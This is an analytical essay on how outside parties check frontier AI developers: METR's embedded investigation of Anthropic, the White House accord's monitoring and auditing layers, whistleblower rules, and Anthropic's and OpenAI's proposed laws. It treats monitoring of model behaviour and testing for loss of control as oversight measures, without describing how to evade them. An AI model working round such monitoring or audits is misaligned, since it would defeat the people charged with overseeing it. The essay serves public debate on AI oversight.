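METR's November report on its investigation of Anthropic's research shows that an outside reviewer can learn a lot about a developer but may not be able to publish all its evidence. METR's staff interviewed Anthropic employees and studied internal data for about 11 weeks. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was responsible for much of the increase. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also wrote that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings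 that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including an analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that investigation, concluded from the report that Anthropic had probably already crossed its research threshold. Within days, Anthropic told investors that it had. METR may have influenced the disclosure, or METR and Anthropic may have reached the same conclusion from the same data. Either way, Anthropic would have found it awkward to keep saying the acceleration was below the threshold.

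### The White House Accord

The accord that President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed in September 2026 asks each company for four layers of control. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text. A company must:

- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- have an independent auditor or evaluator check it too
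- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems

The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn these steps into law. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that, for now, the accord carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it sets no common test method and appoints no common auditor. Each company can therefore hire its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor will examine.

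The auditor's task is to establish whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could truthfully approve a weak control that worked as designed, much as auditors of chemical companies certified management systems without requiring lower emissions. The board committee may matter more at companies where executives have kept safety problems from directors, because a director who receives a critical report from an auditor can't later claim that nobody told him.

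### Pressure from employees

When a developer quietly reinterprets its rules, employees often know long before a regulator does. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the Act to the authorities, or to a colleague with the power to investigate it. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report such concerns internally. The legislature dropped contractors from these protections, although a contractor hired to test a model may be the person who sees the problem.

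Anthropic expanded its own policy against retaliation in early 2026. Employees can now make informal inquiries about possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Anthropic. Such inquiries suit cases like the substituted tests of 2024, where an employee might suspect that a rule required an update but not want to accuse anybody. But if a breach of the voluntary policy is neither illegal nor clearly dangerous, an employee who reports it has to rely mainly on Anthropic's promise not to punish her.

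In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a public letter asking governments to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes this to mean controlling when developers may build AI above a given level of ability.

Executives soon adopted the employees' language. In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedded evaluators, cooperation between industry and democratic governments, and talks with China. Anthropic then gave METR access, and in November it announced its training delay. The letter probably helped, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face incident, which happened the same month and would have worried executives anyway.

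The letter was also milder than the pressure OpenAI's staff applied in 2023, when they threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. AI companies compete hard for researchers, so a credible threat to leave over a weakened rule could hurt a company more than a fine. Amodei writes that when new recruits tell rival companies which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, the rivals almost always become more interested in those practices. thezvi likes this idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in, which would give rivals a false impression of its importance.

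### The laws that developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI have kept a good deal of discretion over their own rules while asking governments to limit every developer's discretion. They would likely accept strict duties that apply to themselves too if they mainly want to bind their rivals. If their main aim is to prevent stricter rules, they would likely favour duties they already meet, a high threshold for government action, and federal rules that override tougher state ones.

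For years Anthropic mostly asked for transparency laws. In the New York Times in June 2025, Amodei opposed a Republican plan to ban state regulation of AI for ten years, and argued that companies might become less willing to disclose information as their models grew more powerful (CNA, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). A year later he said that stronger laws had been hard to design before AI's most radical effects appeared, and that few policymakers had wanted them.

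In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that qualified outsiders test frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and that a government agency be able to block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The rules would apply to developers that trained large models and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Most small rivals would be exempt, which is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic wanted to burden them with paperwork.

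Amodei went further on 30 November. His five proposals, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises them, are:

- a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- evaluators inside each company with employee-like access
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successors
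- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it makes its models more capable

The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is the most informative part of the proposal, because Anthropic has imposed only 14 days on itself. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend that 14-day wait. If the company had wanted a law that was harmless to it, it would have asked for 14 days. A company worried about rivals might well accept only 14 days alone but ask for 60 to 90 for everyone, because a shared delay wouldn't make it fall behind them.

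OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposals a few hours later. They want shared standards to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with room to raise the limits as safety methods improve. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each limit. As InfoCom describes them, the proposals leave open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

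OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that these scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without getting closer to the limit. OpenAI argued that it had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing training without knowing whether rivals applied similar standards. That is a good reason to want a common rule, but without an enforcer, OpenAI would still not know whether its rivals were following it.

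### What developers did about actual bills

Developers have been more cautious when lawmakers were considering a bill. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic asked California to remove most penalties for conduct that hadn't yet caused harm, and after lawmakers accepted many of its changes, it concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. OpenAI instead asked the governor to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

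AI companies and their leaders have also spent money on elections. Brockman has been a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The donations were personal, so they don't prove what OpenAI's policy is, but they are hard to reconcile with his November call for common limits unless he objects only to state laws. According to a journalist quoted by thezvi, Meta put $65 million into its own campaign over AI in the 2026 midterms and later withdrew $25 million.

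The strongest evidence that Anthropic wanted to shape the rules in its own favour is a draft federal bill, leaked in September 2026, that it had given to a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law. It would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, but critics thought the burden of proof was so high that the department would seldom succeed. It also kept California's definition of a catastrophe, whose thresholds for deaths and damage critics considered too high.

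Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to the critics. He said some members of Congress wouldn't support a law unless it also constrained regulation, and that Anthropic would revise the draft to leave states a larger role. He wanted a court to be able to act quickly in an emergency, with safeguards against government abuse. He also noted that the draft would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which thezvi considers a big improvement. Anthropic had not yet decided how to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

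thezvi objected that Anthropic had offered Congress a compromise before anyone had forced one on it. He thinks the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI accidents can't be undone. He judged the draft weaker overall than the bill it was modelled on, the FRONTIER Act. Amodei later conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

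Amodei's November essay instead asked for a federal law that would mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with every rule. Anthropic had no reason to concede this if it only wanted to escape state rules. It may have changed its mind after the criticism, or it may ask for more in an essay than it expects from Congress. The next bill it supports will be better evidence of its position than either document.

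A wish to bind rivals fits Anthropic's record better than OpenAI's, although Anthropic also tried to shape the law in its own favour. Anthropic asked in June for the government to have the power to block models, before the Hugging Face incident made such powers popular, so the request was not just an attempt to get ahead of public anger. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that some sceptics still see the company's warnings as a business strategy. Amodei's plan is also much milder than the permanent ban on superintelligent AI that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed. A company could sincerely believe in pacing and also see that pacing is far better for business than a ban.

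### Making a rule harder to weaken but easy to correct

A good outside check should make it costly to drop a sound rule without trapping a company in a bad one. The tools differ a lot on both counts:

| Tool | Cost of weakening a rule | Correction of a bad rule |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Low if the developer amends first; up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't | Quick, with reasons due within 30 days |
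| EU AI Act and code | Possibly billions if weaker rules break the Act | Quick if the new rule still satisfies the AI Office |
| Embedded evaluators | Bad publicity, and a quiet reinterpretation is harder to hide | They can point out a faulty test, but the developer decides whether to replace it |
| White House Accord | Embarrassment before the board, and perhaps the public | Easy, because companies set their own controls |
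| Whistleblower protection | A higher chance that a secret breach becomes public | Staff can report that a rule is doing harm |
| Amodei's proposed federal law | High, because a developer couldn't amend the legal thresholds | Slow if Congress writes the details, faster if an agency can update them |

These tools would work better together. A $1 million fine is trivial, but a company could lose recruits and customers if METR reported that it had broken its framework. Evaluators who can only publish would have more influence if an agency could act on their findings.

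California could also improve SB 53 without deciding which safety rules are best. It could require a developer to publish a proposed change and its reasons 30 days before the change takes effect, rather than within 30 days afterwards. In the Heron example, outsiders would have a month to object before the shorter test applied. Changes that only added a test or strengthened a safeguard could take effect immediately. Revisions that both added protections and loosened rules, which are the most common kind, would have to wait unless the developer separated the two.

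The law would also need an escape clause for emergencies such as the attack on the hospitals. California's Office of Emergency Services already receives the developers' incident reports, so it could decide whether there was an emergency, but it would need more technical staff to do so within hours.
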